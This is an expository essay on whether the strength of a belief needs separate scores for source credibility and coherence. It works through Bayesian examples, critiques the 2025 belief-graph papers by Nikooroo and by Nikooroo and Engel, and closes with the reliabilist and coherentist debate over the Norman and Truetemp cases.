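# Source credibility and coherence as two separate measures of the strength of a belief

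## What a single number for the strength of a belief leaves out

A belief is a claim that a person, or a system that stores claims about the world, takes to be true. Some beliefs are stronger than others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in an online reference work by academic philosophers, the author reports a strong belief in being alive, fair confidence in still being alive at the next conference presentation, and less confidence that the presentation will go well. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence when they express it as a probability between 0 and 1, so a person who is 80 per cent confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. (A "strong" belief can also mean one that matters to a person's identity, as Van Leeuwen (2022), in *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*, points out; that is a separate subject.)

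A driver may believe that the road ahead is flooded because a friend who lives beside it has just phoned to say so. Another driver may believe it just as firmly because it rained all night and the road usually floods after heavy rain. The first driver's belief rests on a source, and its strength depends on how good that source is. Source reliability is how accurate a source's reports actually are. People and systems can't observe this directly, so they rely on an estimate of it, called source credibility. The two can differ widely. A successful fraudster, for example, has high credibility with the victims but very low reliability.

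The driver who reasons from the rain relies instead on other beliefs. Coherence is how much the beliefs in a set support one another, and fit is how much support one belief gets from the rest. The two can differ, because a set can be very coherent overall and still contain one belief unrelated to the others.

If both drivers report a credence of 0.8, the number shows how firmly each believes but not why. Nikooroo (2025), in *Toward a Graph-Theoretic Model of Belief*, objects to single-number measures for this reason and proposes giving each belief two scores, one for its source and one for its support from other beliefs. The omission matters only when the believer learns something new.

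### One report, in numbers

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a credence of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. For a report, the rule is:

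odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

If a claim is as likely to be true as false, the odds that it is true are 1. Suppose a source affirms a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. When the source affirms this claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise to 1 × 4 = 4, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

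The final credence of 0.8 matches the source's 80% only because the claim started at 0.5. The same report would have raised a credence of 0.1 to about 0.31 (odds from 1/9 to 4/9) and a credence of 0.9 to about 0.97 (odds from 9 to 36). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the same point with mortality figures. Of the Americans who died during 2000, 57% were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who survived the year. Learning that a randomly chosen American was in that age group therefore multiplies the odds that he or she died by about ten. But that person's probability of death was only about 8%, because fewer than 1% of all Americans died that year.

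In Bayes' rule, the credibility of the source sets the likelihood ratio, while what the believer's other beliefs imply about the claim is already included in the prior odds. Multiplying the two gives one figure, and many different pairs give the same figure. A source that guesses affirms true and false claims equally often, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a claim with a probability of 0.8 before its report still has a probability of 0.8 afterwards. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, uses a case like this to separate trust in an observation from the probability of what is observed. When an untrusted source repeats something one already believes, the trust is low and the probability is high.

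### Two beliefs at 0.8

Suppose a traveller holds two unrelated beliefs. Belief A is that the bridge on the north road is closed. The traveller had no idea either way until a neighbour said it was closed. The traveller credits this neighbour with the 80% and 20% record above, so A has a strength of 0.8.

Belief B is that the bakery in the next village is open today. Nobody has said anything about the bakery. B gets its strength from a neighbouring belief N, that today is market day in the village. The bakery opens on four market days out of five and on half of all other days. B therefore has a strength of 0.8 too, but without N its strength would be 0.5.

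The traveller then learns that the neighbour was only guessing about the bridge. The likelihood ratio of the report drops from 4 to 1, and A falls back to 0.5. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on how agreement among reports affects belief in them, shows more generally that reports from "randomizers" leave confidence in their content unchanged. B does not change. Suppose instead the traveller learns that the village has moved its market to another day, so N is false. Then B falls to 0.5 and A does not change.

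| What the traveller learns | Credence in A (from a source) | Credence in B (from belief N) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The source of A was guessing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| N is false | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A traveller who had written down only "A: 0.8, B: 0.8" could not tell from the note which belief to lower. The note would not help with favourable news either. Suppose the neighbour was not guessing after all, and now adds that the bakery is open. That is new evidence for B, and it raises the odds from 4 to 16, a credence of about 0.94. If the neighbour only repeats that the bridge is closed, the traveller has learned nothing new and A should stay at 0.8. Multiplying the odds by 4 again would raise A to 0.94 as well, but this would be double counting, or letting the same evidence raise a belief twice.

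The same evidence can also be counted twice, once as fit and again through the source. The neighbour's only reason for thinking the bakery is open may be that it is market day. The remark about the bakery then rests on N, which has already raised B once, so the jump to 0.94 is a mistake. To avoid it, the traveller needs to know why the neighbour thinks the bakery is open, as well as how often the neighbour is right.

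### What probability theory keeps

A defender of credences can answer that the fault lies with the bare number and that probability theory itself keeps everything the traveller needs. Let the traveller have a credence of 0.99 that it is market day, and a credence of 0.01 that the neighbour is guessing, where a guesser says "closed" half the time. Then

credence in A = 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.797

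credence in B = 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.797

Both credences round to 0.8, but the traveller's conditional credences, which suppose some further claim to be true, differ between the two beliefs. Given that the neighbour is guessing, A has a credence of 0.5 and B stays at 0.797. Given that it is not market day, A has a credence of 0.797 and B has 0.5.

Nikooroo holds that Bayesian models do not distinguish trust in a source from support within the belief system. This objection is fair to a model that gives each belief only a single credence, but too strong for one that includes a full set of conditional credences.

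This defence works only if the traveller treated the report as a report when it arrived, and allowed for the possibility of a guess. Suppose the traveller simply raised A from 0.5 to 0.8 on hearing the neighbour. Before that, whether the neighbour was guessing had no bearing on whether the bridge was closed. Raising A directly leaves the two claims unrelated, so later discovering the guess would leave A at 0.8. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem of this form against conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule of ruling out whatever the evidence excludes and rescaling the rest. His problem concerns perception, as when a person sees that a bike is a certain colour and later has reason to doubt their own colour vision. Miller, a philosopher at Rice University, thinks Weisberg is too pessimistic. In his view, a Bayesian account of learning from perception has a second component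 besides conditionalization, which can create the missing connection. Whoever is right about perception, the traveller can avoid this problem by updating on the fact that the neighbour said "closed" and keeping the neighbour's credibility in the calculation.

A related problem arises when a program updates linked beliefs. If market day makes an open bakery more likely, then an open bakery makes market day more likely, and a program that passes these effects back and forth could raise both beliefs without end. In 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*, solved this for tree-shaped networks of linked claims by storing two quantities for each claim. One is the support it gets from claims above it in the tree, such as its causes, and the other is the support it gets from evidence below. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, is the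 strength of the belief. Before the program uses a neighbouring claim's strength to update a claim, it divides out what the claim being updated contributed to that strength, so it doesn't count the same evidence again.

A year later, Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* extended the method to claims with several causes. In their example, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding, and on the drive home he hears a radio report of an earthquake. The earthquake could have set off the alarm, so a burglary becomes less likely, although Holmes has no reason to trust his neighbour any less. Pearl's division between support from above and from below differs from the division between fit and source, but it shows that a program can follow probability theory exactly and still need more than one number per belief.

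The calculation for the traveller also raises a difficulty for keeping two separate scores. "The neighbour is not guessing" supported A in the same way that "it is market day" supported B. On this view, a source's credibility is one more belief in the set, and support from a source is a special case of support from another belief. A record of which beliefs depend on which would then replace both scores. Not all philosophers would accept this merger so quickly, since they disagree about whether a belief is justified by its reliable origin or by its coherence with other beliefs.

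### Three meanings of "coherence"

Writers on belief use "coherence" for three properties. The weakest is logical consistency, which requires only that the claims could all be true together. "The bridge is closed" and "the bakery is open" are consistent, but neither gives any reason to believe the other.

In Bayesian writing, coherence usually means that a person's credences obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of someone who breaks them, with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. These sum to 1.05 instead of 1. If the person pays for bets in proportion to credence, they will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the person spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

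The third meaning is mutual support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum of money the next day. None of them follows logically from the other two, but each becomes more probable if the others are true. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set as coherent when the rest of the set, taken together, raises the probability of each member. Laurence BonJour's later criteria separate mutual support from consistency. A coherent set of beliefs must be consistent, and its coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferential links between the beliefs.

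The traveller's beliefs about the bridge and the bakery are consistent, and their credences obey the probability axioms, but the beliefs do not cohere in Lewis's sense. From here on, "coherence" means only mutual support.

### "Credibility" and "confidence"

"Credibility" is a more confusing word, because authors use it in conflicting ways. Nikooroo uses it to mean trust in the source, apart from any support within the set of beliefs. In *Credibility Discounting in the Theory of Approximate Reasoning* (2013), the credibility of a piece of evidence can depend on how compatible it is with other evidence of higher priority, so it is partly a measure of fit. The Admiralty Code, a scheme for grading military intelligence, applies the word to the report and grades the source separately.

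Some writers apply the word "credibility" to both sources and claims. *Implementing Integrity Constraints in an Existing Belief Revision System* describes a program that decides which beliefs to give up when they conflict, and its users can rank both sources and beliefs by credibility. The program's designers assume that a more credible source delivers more credible information. Lisa is more credible than Bart, for example, so her claim "It is snowing" ranks above his claim "Homer is fat." This is a sensible rule of thumb, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee it. If Lisa's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and Bart's has 2, and their claims start at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, Lisa's claim ends at about 0.31 and Bart's at about 0.95.

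The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. Richardson separates three uses of it: trust in an observation, the certainty a person already has, and the measured error rate of an instrument or other source. Nikooroo uses it in a fourth sense, for the score in his graph that measures how much support a belief gets from other beliefs.

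## The 2025 belief graph, in which each belief has two scores

In August 2025 Nikooroo proposed replacing the single number with a belief graph, a network whose nodes are beliefs and whose links show how one belief bears on another. A belief system has four parts, written (N, E, cred, conf). N is a finite set of beliefs, and E is a set of one-way links between them. The function cred gives each belief a credibility score from 0 to 1 for its source, and the function conf gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1 for its fit with the other beliefs.

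A link can have one of three labels. One belief supports another when it gives a reason for it, contradicts another when it undermines it, and qualifies another when it adds context. Links may form loops, so two beliefs can support each other.

Nikooroo objects to argumentation models as well as Bayesian ones. Argumentation models represent a debate as a network of claims that attack or support one another, and typically end with a verdict of accepted, rejected or undecided. Two scores can show states that one score can't. A remark by a good doctor may have high credibility but low confidence because it connects with nothing else the patient knows, while a rumour may have low credibility but high confidence because it agrees with everything the listener already thinks.

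Nikooroo illustrates this with ten beliefs about COVID-19 vaccines. Six of them have these scores:

| Belief | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Studies confirm vaccine safety | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Vaccines are safe | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Vaccines developed quickly | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| mRNA is untested tech | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Natural immunity is better | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Data availability is limited | 0.30 | 0.65 |

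"Vaccines developed quickly" comes from a trusted source but has only middling support. "Data availability is limited" comes from a poor source, but the other beliefs reinforce it. The last three beliefs all have an average score of 0.475, so a program that stored only the average could not distinguish them.

The traveller's two beliefs from the previous section are harder to score. The belief that the bridge is closed has a credibility of 0.8 because it came from the neighbour, but it has little or no confidence because nothing else supports it. The belief that the bakery is open has high confidence, but nobody told the traveller about the bakery. The function cred must still return a number for this belief, and Nikooroo gives no rule for a belief without a source. Returning 0 would wrongly imply a bad source, and returning 0.5 a mediocre one.

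### Who sets the confidence score

Nikooroo describes confidence as support that arises from the structure of the graph, but the same paper treats it as "supplied externally", meaning that a user assigns it by hand. The definition allows a user to give a confidence of 0.9 to a belief that all its neighbours contradict.

Nikooroo regards this freedom as useful because a mismatch between the assigned score and the links can reveal a problem. For instance, a belief with high confidence and no support in the graph is one form of what the paper calls structural incoherence. But the score is then the user's judgement, and the links only provide a check on it. A user who enters 0.6 for "Vaccines are safe" may well be thinking of the source's reputation, which the second score was supposed to keep separate from confidence.

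The paper suggests how a later version might compute the score instead. A belief's confidence would be proportional to the sum of its supporters' confidences, each multiplied by the weight of its link to the belief. This calculation needs some initial confidence to start from, because a belief with no supporters would otherwise get 0. If the support links form no loops, every chain of support starts from such a belief, so every belief would get 0.

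The definition of coherence also departs from mutual support and is closer to logical consistency. Nikooroo calls a set of beliefs locally coherent if the links inside it are all support or qualification, with no contradiction. Two beliefs with no link between them pass this test, so the closed bridge and the open bakery would count as locally coherent.

### Computing confidence from the links

Two months later Nikooroo and Engel (2025), in *Belief Graphs with Reasoning Zones*, supplied the missing calculation. It starts from a prior for each belief, which they call b, and builds the prior partly from credibility:

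b = λ × (credibility ÷ highest credibility in the graph) + (1 − λ) × baseline

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much credibility counts against a baseline that does not depend on the source. The program then updates all the confidences together, again and again, with the rule

T(x) = clip((1 − α)b + αMx)

Here x is the list of current confidences, and M is a table of link weights in which support counts as positive and contradiction as negative, multiplied by a penalty η. The number α, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the result that comes from the links. The clip function turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1.

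Suppose two beliefs, C and D, support each other with full weight, and α is 0.5. C has a good source and a prior of 0.9, while D has a poor source and a prior of 0.3. The program starts from the priors. The first update gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 for C and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 for D. The second gives 0.75 and 0.45, the third gives 0.675 and 0.525, and the values settle at 0.7 and 0.5. These values are a fixed point, meaning that another update would not change them, and Nikooroo and Engel report them as the confidence in each belief.

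The paper proves that there is exactly one fixed point whenever α times the largest factor by which M can stretch a list of numbers is less than 1. In the example that product is 0.5, and the distance from the final values halves with every update. The starting values don't affect the final values, so a program can resume from the old confidences after the graph changes.

A belief with no links ends with a confidence of (1 − α)b. The traveller's belief about the bridge, with a prior of 0.8 and an α of 0.5, would end at 0.4, so the method discounts a good report with no links. Without each other, C would have ended at 0.45 and D at 0.15. The final score therefore mixes source and fit, as a credence does. Anyone who still has the prior can subtract (1 − α)b from an unclipped score to see what the links added.

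Nikooroo and Engel let credibility enter only the prior, and they require the weight of a link to reflect only how strongly one belief bears on another. They argue that also putting source trust into the link weights would count it twice. They are right for their own update rule, because C passes its confidence on to D, and that confidence already includes C's prior, which reflects the credibility of C's source.

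Other designs put trust into the links. *Plato's Cave* (2026), which describes a system for checking research papers, multiplies the strength of each link by a factor that grows with trust in the belief at its start. A floor keeps the factor above zero, so that low trust early on does not wipe out the rest of the graph. With a floor of 0.2 and the simplest setting of the formula, a link of strength 0.8 from a belief with a trust of 0.5 would drop to 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.48. Such a design counts trust twice if trust also reaches the next belief by another route.

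Even under the ban, a belief's credibility affects the confidence of other beliefs. If C's source turned out to be poor, C's prior would fall, and D's confidence would fall with it. This is sensible, since a reason from a bad source is weaker. But it means that confidence depends on credibility, whereas the August paper had assumed that the two functions were independent.

### Four problems with the calculation

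Nikooroo and Engel state as a lemma that raising priors can never lower any belief's confidence, and they recommend using this property to check whether a program works correctly. The lemma is false when the graph contains contradictions. For example, two beliefs might contradict each other with full weight, with an α of 0.5 and a penalty of 1. If both priors are 0.5, each confidence must equal 0.25 minus half the other, so both settle at 0.167. Raising only the first prior to 0.9 raises the first belief's confidence to 0.433 but lowers the second's to 0.033.

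| Priors | First confidence | Second confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.033 |

This behaviour is reasonable, because a better source for one side of a contradiction should weaken the other side. The lemma holds for graphs with only support links, where every term in the sum is positive. But a programmer who used it as an audit on a graph with contradictions could reject a correct program.

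Another problem comes from dividing by the highest credibility in the graph. Let λ be 1, so that the prior depends on credibility alone. Every belief then gets a prior of 1 whether all the sources have a credibility of 0.2 or all have 0.9, so a graph built from gossip would look as well sourced as one built from court records. Adding a single belief with a credibility of 0.9 to the first graph would cut all the other priors from 1 to 0.22, even if the new belief had nothing to do with them. Nikooroo and Engel present this indifference to scale as intended, and propose to confirm it by halving and doubling all the scores. Credibility already lies between 0 and 1, so it could be used undivided, which would remove the problem.

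The direction of support also appears to be reversed. In the printed definitions, a belief's row in M holds its links to the beliefs it supports, so multiplying M by x adds up the confidence of those beliefs and credits it to the supporter. Suppose A supports B, B does not support A, both priors are 0.5 and α is 0.5. A ends at 0.375 and B at 0.25, so B gains nothing from A's support. Nikooroo and Engel clearly mean the opposite, because they argue elsewhere that weakening a belief's support for others lowers confidence further down the chain. Swapping the rows and columns of M would fix the example and leave the condition for a unique fixed point unchanged. The two worked examples above give the same results either way, because their links run in both directions.

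The last problem arises after the confidences have settled. Nikooroo and Engel let a reasoning program work on a group of beliefs and propose changes to the links or to credibility. Changes to credibility then alter the priors. Safeguards keep the updated calculation stable but don't prevent double counting. In the earlier example, C and D settled at 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose the program proposes D's new confidence, 0.5, as D's credibility, and the system moves D's prior halfway there, from 0.3 to 0.4. The next calculation gives C 0.733 and D 0.567. Repeating the cycle pushes both towards 0.9 without any new information, because C's support raises D once through the link and again through D's prior.

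Some changes to credibility are legitimate. If someone checks several claims from D's source and finds them correct, that is evidence that the source is reliable. But the program would need a record of why the credibility changed, and the proposed calculation keeps only the new number.

### Zones, and what the experiments measured

Nikooroo and Engel compute confidence to find "reasoning zones", groups of beliefs within which a program can safely use ordinary logic even if the whole graph contains contradictions. The program first drops every belief whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then ignores the direction of the remaining links and marks each linked pair as positive or negative, depending on whether support or contradiction has more weight. A group is a zone if it is balanced, meaning every closed loop of links contains an even number of negative ones. The mathematician Frank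 Harary showed in 1953 that a network is balanced exactly when its members divide into two camps, with only positive links inside each camp and only negative links between them.

A balanced zone can still contain a contradiction, which makes it unsafe to reason from with ordinary logic. Two beliefs that contradict each other form no loop, so they are balanced, with one belief in each camp. If both have a prior of 1, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 1, both end with a confidence of 0.667. With a threshold of 0.6, both pass and together form a zone. All these settings lie within the ranges that Nikooroo and Engel propose to test. In ordinary logic anything follows from a claim and its negation, so a program that reasoned from the whole zone could derive any claim. Restricting the program to one camp at a time would avoid this, and Nikooroo's August definition of local coherence would have excluded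 the pair.

The October paper tests the method on artificial graphs of 2,000 beliefs. In the main test, each graph contains three planted zones of 200 beliefs with many support links and no contradictions inside, and sparse links of both kinds elsewhere. The program has to find the planted zones. Its score is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is how much of what the program reports belongs to a planted zone, and recall is how much of the planted zones the program finds. With precision P and recall R,

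F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

so a program that does badly on either fraction gets a low score. A perfect result is 1.

Nikooroo and Engel's method scored about 0.10 to 0.13 when they compared whole zones. Plain clustering, which groups densely linked beliefs and ignores whether the links are positive or negative, scored 0.85 to 0.90. A method that spreads scores along unsigned links scored 0.17 to 0.20. A program that reported the whole graph as one zone would have had an F1 of 0.18, from a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. The results were closer when the comparison counted individual beliefs. The unsigned spreading method scored highest, at 0.11 to 0.12, Nikooroo and Engel's method scored a little lower, and clustering gave erratic results, many near zero.

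Nikooroo and Engel attribute the gap to their method's caution about what to include and to the test graphs, whose planted zones contain mostly support links and so favour clustering. This may explain part of the gap, but their conclusion still describes the zone recovery as accurate, which is inconsistent with these figures.

The experiments set each belief's prior to the total of its outgoing support weights instead of basing it on credibility. The program had already rescaled those weights to sum to 1, so nearly every belief had a prior of 1. The results therefore did not test the paper's main idea, which is to separate the credibility of a belief's source from the belief's fit with other beliefs.

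This choice may also have removed the information in the confidence scores. The main test used an α of 0.6 and a penalty of 1. In a planted-zone graph, almost every belief seems to have both outgoing support links and outgoing contradiction links, and the program rescaled the weights of each kind to sum to 1. Support and contradiction therefore cancel when all confidences are equal, and the first update sets these beliefs to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Further updates leave them there. A threshold can't separate strong beliefs from weak ones if they all have a confidence of 0.4.

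Nikooroo and Engel also tested whether zones survive sudden contradictions, and they report high stability. But each shock affected only 40 of the 2,000 beliefs, with a strength of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it cut an affected belief's outgoing support by less than 1%. The cut was also the same for all of that belief's support links, so rescaling the weights to sum to 1 undid it. The test is therefore little evidence of how the graph would respond to a serious contradiction, such as the discovery that a major source had lied.

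### The Bayesian reply

The weak experiments don't settle whether belief needs two scores, because a better calculation could replace this one. A Bayesian would object to the premise that it needs two, for the reason the traveller's conditional credences illustrated. The full objection uses a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of the claims in a model and can include each source's reliability as a claim.

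Bovens and Hartmann build a small model of this kind in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, with four yes-or-no variables: whether a scientific hypothesis is true, whether a testable consequence of it holds, whether an instrument is reliable, and whether the instrument reports the consequence. A reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one reports the consequence with a fixed probability, whether or not it holds. The report depends directly on the consequence and on the instrument's reliability, and the consequence depends directly on the hypothesis.

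In their numerical example, the hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, the instrument has a 1/2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report half the time. The consequence has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. After a positive report, the probability of the hypothesis is 5/8. Learning that the instrument is reliable would raise this to 3/4, and learning that it is unreliable would return it to 1/2. These two values can be calculated from the model but not from the 5/8 alone.

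The same model shows why the two scores can't stay independent. Before the report, whether the hypothesis is true has no bearing on whether the instrument is reliable. After the report, learning that the hypothesis is true raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 1/2 to 3/5, and learning that the hypothesis is false lowers that probability to 1/3.

Bayesians answered a similar objection long before the belief graph. In the 1980s some researchers argued that probability could not distinguish a sure judgement from an unsure one, and they proposed using probabilities of probabilities. Pearl (2013) replied in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, written in 1987, that an ordinary model already contains the distinction. He compares an ordinary coin with one that a dishonest gambler made in a basement. Both have a probability of 0.5 of landing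 heads. For the gambler's coin, however, Pearl supposes an 80% chance that it is fair, a 10% chance that its probability of heads is 0.6 and a 10% chance that it is 0.4. The spread of those values measures how unsure the judgement is, and it comes from the same model that produced the 0.5.

New evidence can narrow the spread. In another of Pearl's examples, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. The chance is 0.53 overall but ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 across the possible combinations, with a standard deviation of 0.078. After a committee member rules out the suspension and the forecast is for rain, the chance rises to about 0.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063.

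In *Higher Order Probabilities*, also written in 1987, Kyburg (2013) used algebra to reach a similar conclusion, that a single joint distribution over both layers can replace a second layer of probabilities. He added that many joint distributions have the same marginal distributions, so looking only at the marginals can lose information. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) also states that such higher-order probabilities derive entirely from the original model, and explores ways to compute them in practice.

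Kyburg's remark about totals also applies to two scores. Suppose the neighbour told the traveller that the bridge was closed, and a miller with an equally good record said that the ford was flooded. Both beliefs have a credibility of 0.8 and no support from other beliefs. If the traveller learns that the neighbour was guessing, only the belief about the bridge should change, but the two beliefs have identical scores. The traveller also needs to know which source each belief came from. Nikooroo and Engel come close to this with authority nodes, which have a fixed confidence and can support or contradict other beliefs. If the neighbour were such a node, a link would lead from the neighbour to the belief about the bridge. But then trust in a source would pass along a link like any other support.

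The Bayesian reply is incomplete because a joint distribution contains the information but does not label it, so someone has to decide which variables describe sources. Pearl acknowledges a related difficulty. The spread in a judgement depends on which other facts one allows to vary, and a clever enough choice can produce almost any spread. He allows only the direct causes of an event and of the observations already made. Two models with the same joint distribution but reversed causal arrows can therefore give different degrees of sureness. The source score in a belief graph needs no such analysis, because whoever enters a belief states its credibility directly.

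### Where two scores still help

A belief graph with two scores per claim takes little storage, but a Bayesian network takes only about twice as much. With 20 claims, each with one report and one source whose reliability is uncertain, there are 60 yes-or-no variables, and a full table of their combinations would have more than a billion billion entries. Bovens and Hartmann avoid this table by using a Bayesian network, which only needs the probability of each variable given the variables that directly influence it. If no claim depends directly on more than two others, 180 numbers are enough. A belief graph of the same claims would have 40 scores and at most 40 link weights.

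The larger saving is in finding the numbers. A Bayesian network needs a prior for every claim that nothing else in it influences, and conditional probabilities for the rest. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, an earlier paper by Bovens and Hartmann, derives the credence in a set of reports from how expected the reports were, how reliable the sources are and how well the reports cohere, with the effect of coherence depending on reliability. It acknowledges that a probabilistic approach is "informationally more demanding" than a purely logical one. An editor who maintains thousands of claims may be able to grade the source of each and mark which claims conflict, but probably can't say how likely each claim would be if two others were true and a third false.

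A belief graph can also hold contradictions that credences can't. Credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1, but in Nikooroo's graph both may have high scores, and the link between them records the conflict. This advantage is limited, because a Bayesian network can represent two sources that contradict each other without any inconsistency. It records that each source made its claim and divides the credence between the two claims. The belief graph helps most before anyone has made that division, for example when claims enter a database faster than people can weigh them.

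The third benefit is that users could find errors by examining beliefs whose two scores diverge, as Nikooroo wants them to. Many errors would plausibly show up there. The philosophers Trpin and Justin tested a related idea in computer simulations, in which some agents treated a fall in the coherence of their beliefs as a sign that something had gone wrong. This made their beliefs more accurate when the evidence contained random errors, but tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased. In a belief graph, a biased source could supply many claims that support one another, and all of them would get high confidence. A true report that contradicted them would get low confidence, and a user who followed the scores would examine it first.

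## Two thought experiments that set reliability against coherence

A biased source that fills a belief graph with mutually supporting claims creates a small version of a case philosophers have argued over since the 1980s, in which a person's beliefs all fit together but most of them are false. Philosophers have also argued over the opposite case, in which a belief comes from an excellent source but fits with nothing else the person believes. Both cases belong to a debate about justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. Justification differs from truth, since a lucky guess is true but not justified, and from strength, since a religious fanatic may be unable to doubt a belief they have no good reason for. The debate matters here because it concerns what the strength of a belief ought to depend on.

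### The regress of reasons

People usually justify a belief by citing another belief, which needs its own justification, and so on. In *Epistemology*, BonJour lists four ways such a chain can go: it can reach a belief that has no justification, continue forever, loop back on itself, or stop at a belief that is justified without help from any other belief.

An endless chain of reasons does not help to justify a belief. In BonJour's example, a person believes, for every number n, that there are at least n armadillos on the desk. Each belief follows from the next, since a desk with at least three armadillos on it also has at least two, yet none of the beliefs is justified. Foundationalists therefore think the chain stops, usually at beliefs about one's own present experience.

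Coherentists hold that only a belief can justify a belief, so they must accept some kind of loop, and a simple loop would be circular reasoning. BonJour's solution, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), was that justification belongs first to the whole system of beliefs, if the system is coherent enough, rather than passing along a line from one belief to the next. Each belief gets its justification from its place in the system. In an example from his textbook, a person watching four birds believes of each that it is a crow and that it is black, and also believes that all crows are black and that all black birds are crows. Each of these ten beliefs gets some support from the others.

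Keith Lehrer, another coherentist, described coherence differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a person is justified in accepting a claim when the other things the person accepts can answer every objection to it. One possible objection is that the person is not a good judge of such matters.

Reliabilists end the regress by looking at how a belief came about. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, often produce false ones, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Seeing a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards justifies the belief that it is a goat better than glimpsing it from far away does, because distant glimpses mislead more often.

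Reasoning and memory need a slightly different test, since they can't be expected to turn false beliefs into true ones. Goldman calls them conditionally reliable if their results are mostly true when the beliefs they start from are true. Perception doesn't start from beliefs, so the chain of reasons can end there.

Coherentists hold that a belief's justification depends on what the person believes now, while Goldman holds that it depends on the belief's history. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence years ago but has forgotten the evidence still has a justified belief, even if they can't say why. A complete description of a person's present beliefs and the links between them would therefore leave out the history that Goldman's view requires.

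The success rate of a process depends on how it is described, and the process behind any belief fits many descriptions. "Seeing", "seeing at dusk" and "seeing a goat at dusk from a moving car" may all have different rates, and a description that fits only one occasion will have a rate of either 0 or 100%. Goldman thought that ordinary judgement uses broad descriptions, but he could not give a rule for choosing them. The same problem affects any score for a source, since a neighbour who is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about roads and much less often about shops.

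### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 BonJour attacked reliabilism with a series of cases about clairvoyants, which he used again in his 1985 book. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli 2013) describes them. In each case a reliable power of clairvoyance leads a person to believe that the President is in New York. Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and has failed. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. Norman has no evidence either way about the power or the President's location.

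BonJour held that none of the four is justified, including Norman. Somebody who knew about Norman's power could use him as people use a thermometer, but Norman doesn't know about it and can't use himself that way. BonJour also imagined that Norman has ordinary evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on either that belief or his clairvoyant one, it would be rational to choose the belief about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance is completely reliable.

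Lehrer's case, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes, replaces clairvoyance with a device. A surgeon puts it in the head of a man called Truetemp without telling him. The device contains a very accurate thermometer and causes him to think of the correct temperature. Truetemp accepts these thoughts and never wonders where they come from. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature. On Lehrer's theory, Truetemp could not answer a critic who objected that thoughts that come from nowhere are no guide to the temperature.

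Both cases are meant to show that a reliable source is not enough to justify a belief. Bayes' rule shows why Norman's position looks so weak from the inside. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.05 to the President being in New York, and 0.001 to his own clairvoyance. If he is clairvoyant, he has the thought "New York" exactly when it is true. If he is not, he has it 5% of the time, whatever the truth. By his own estimates, the likelihood ratio of the thought is

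(0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) / (0.999 × 0.05) = 1.02

so his credence should rise only from 0.05 to 0.051. The real likelihood ratio is infinite, because his power never produces the thought when it is false. If he had given his clairvoyance a probability of 0.5, his credence would have risen to 0.525. BonJour's description leaves Norman with no evidence for choosing one starting figure over the other.

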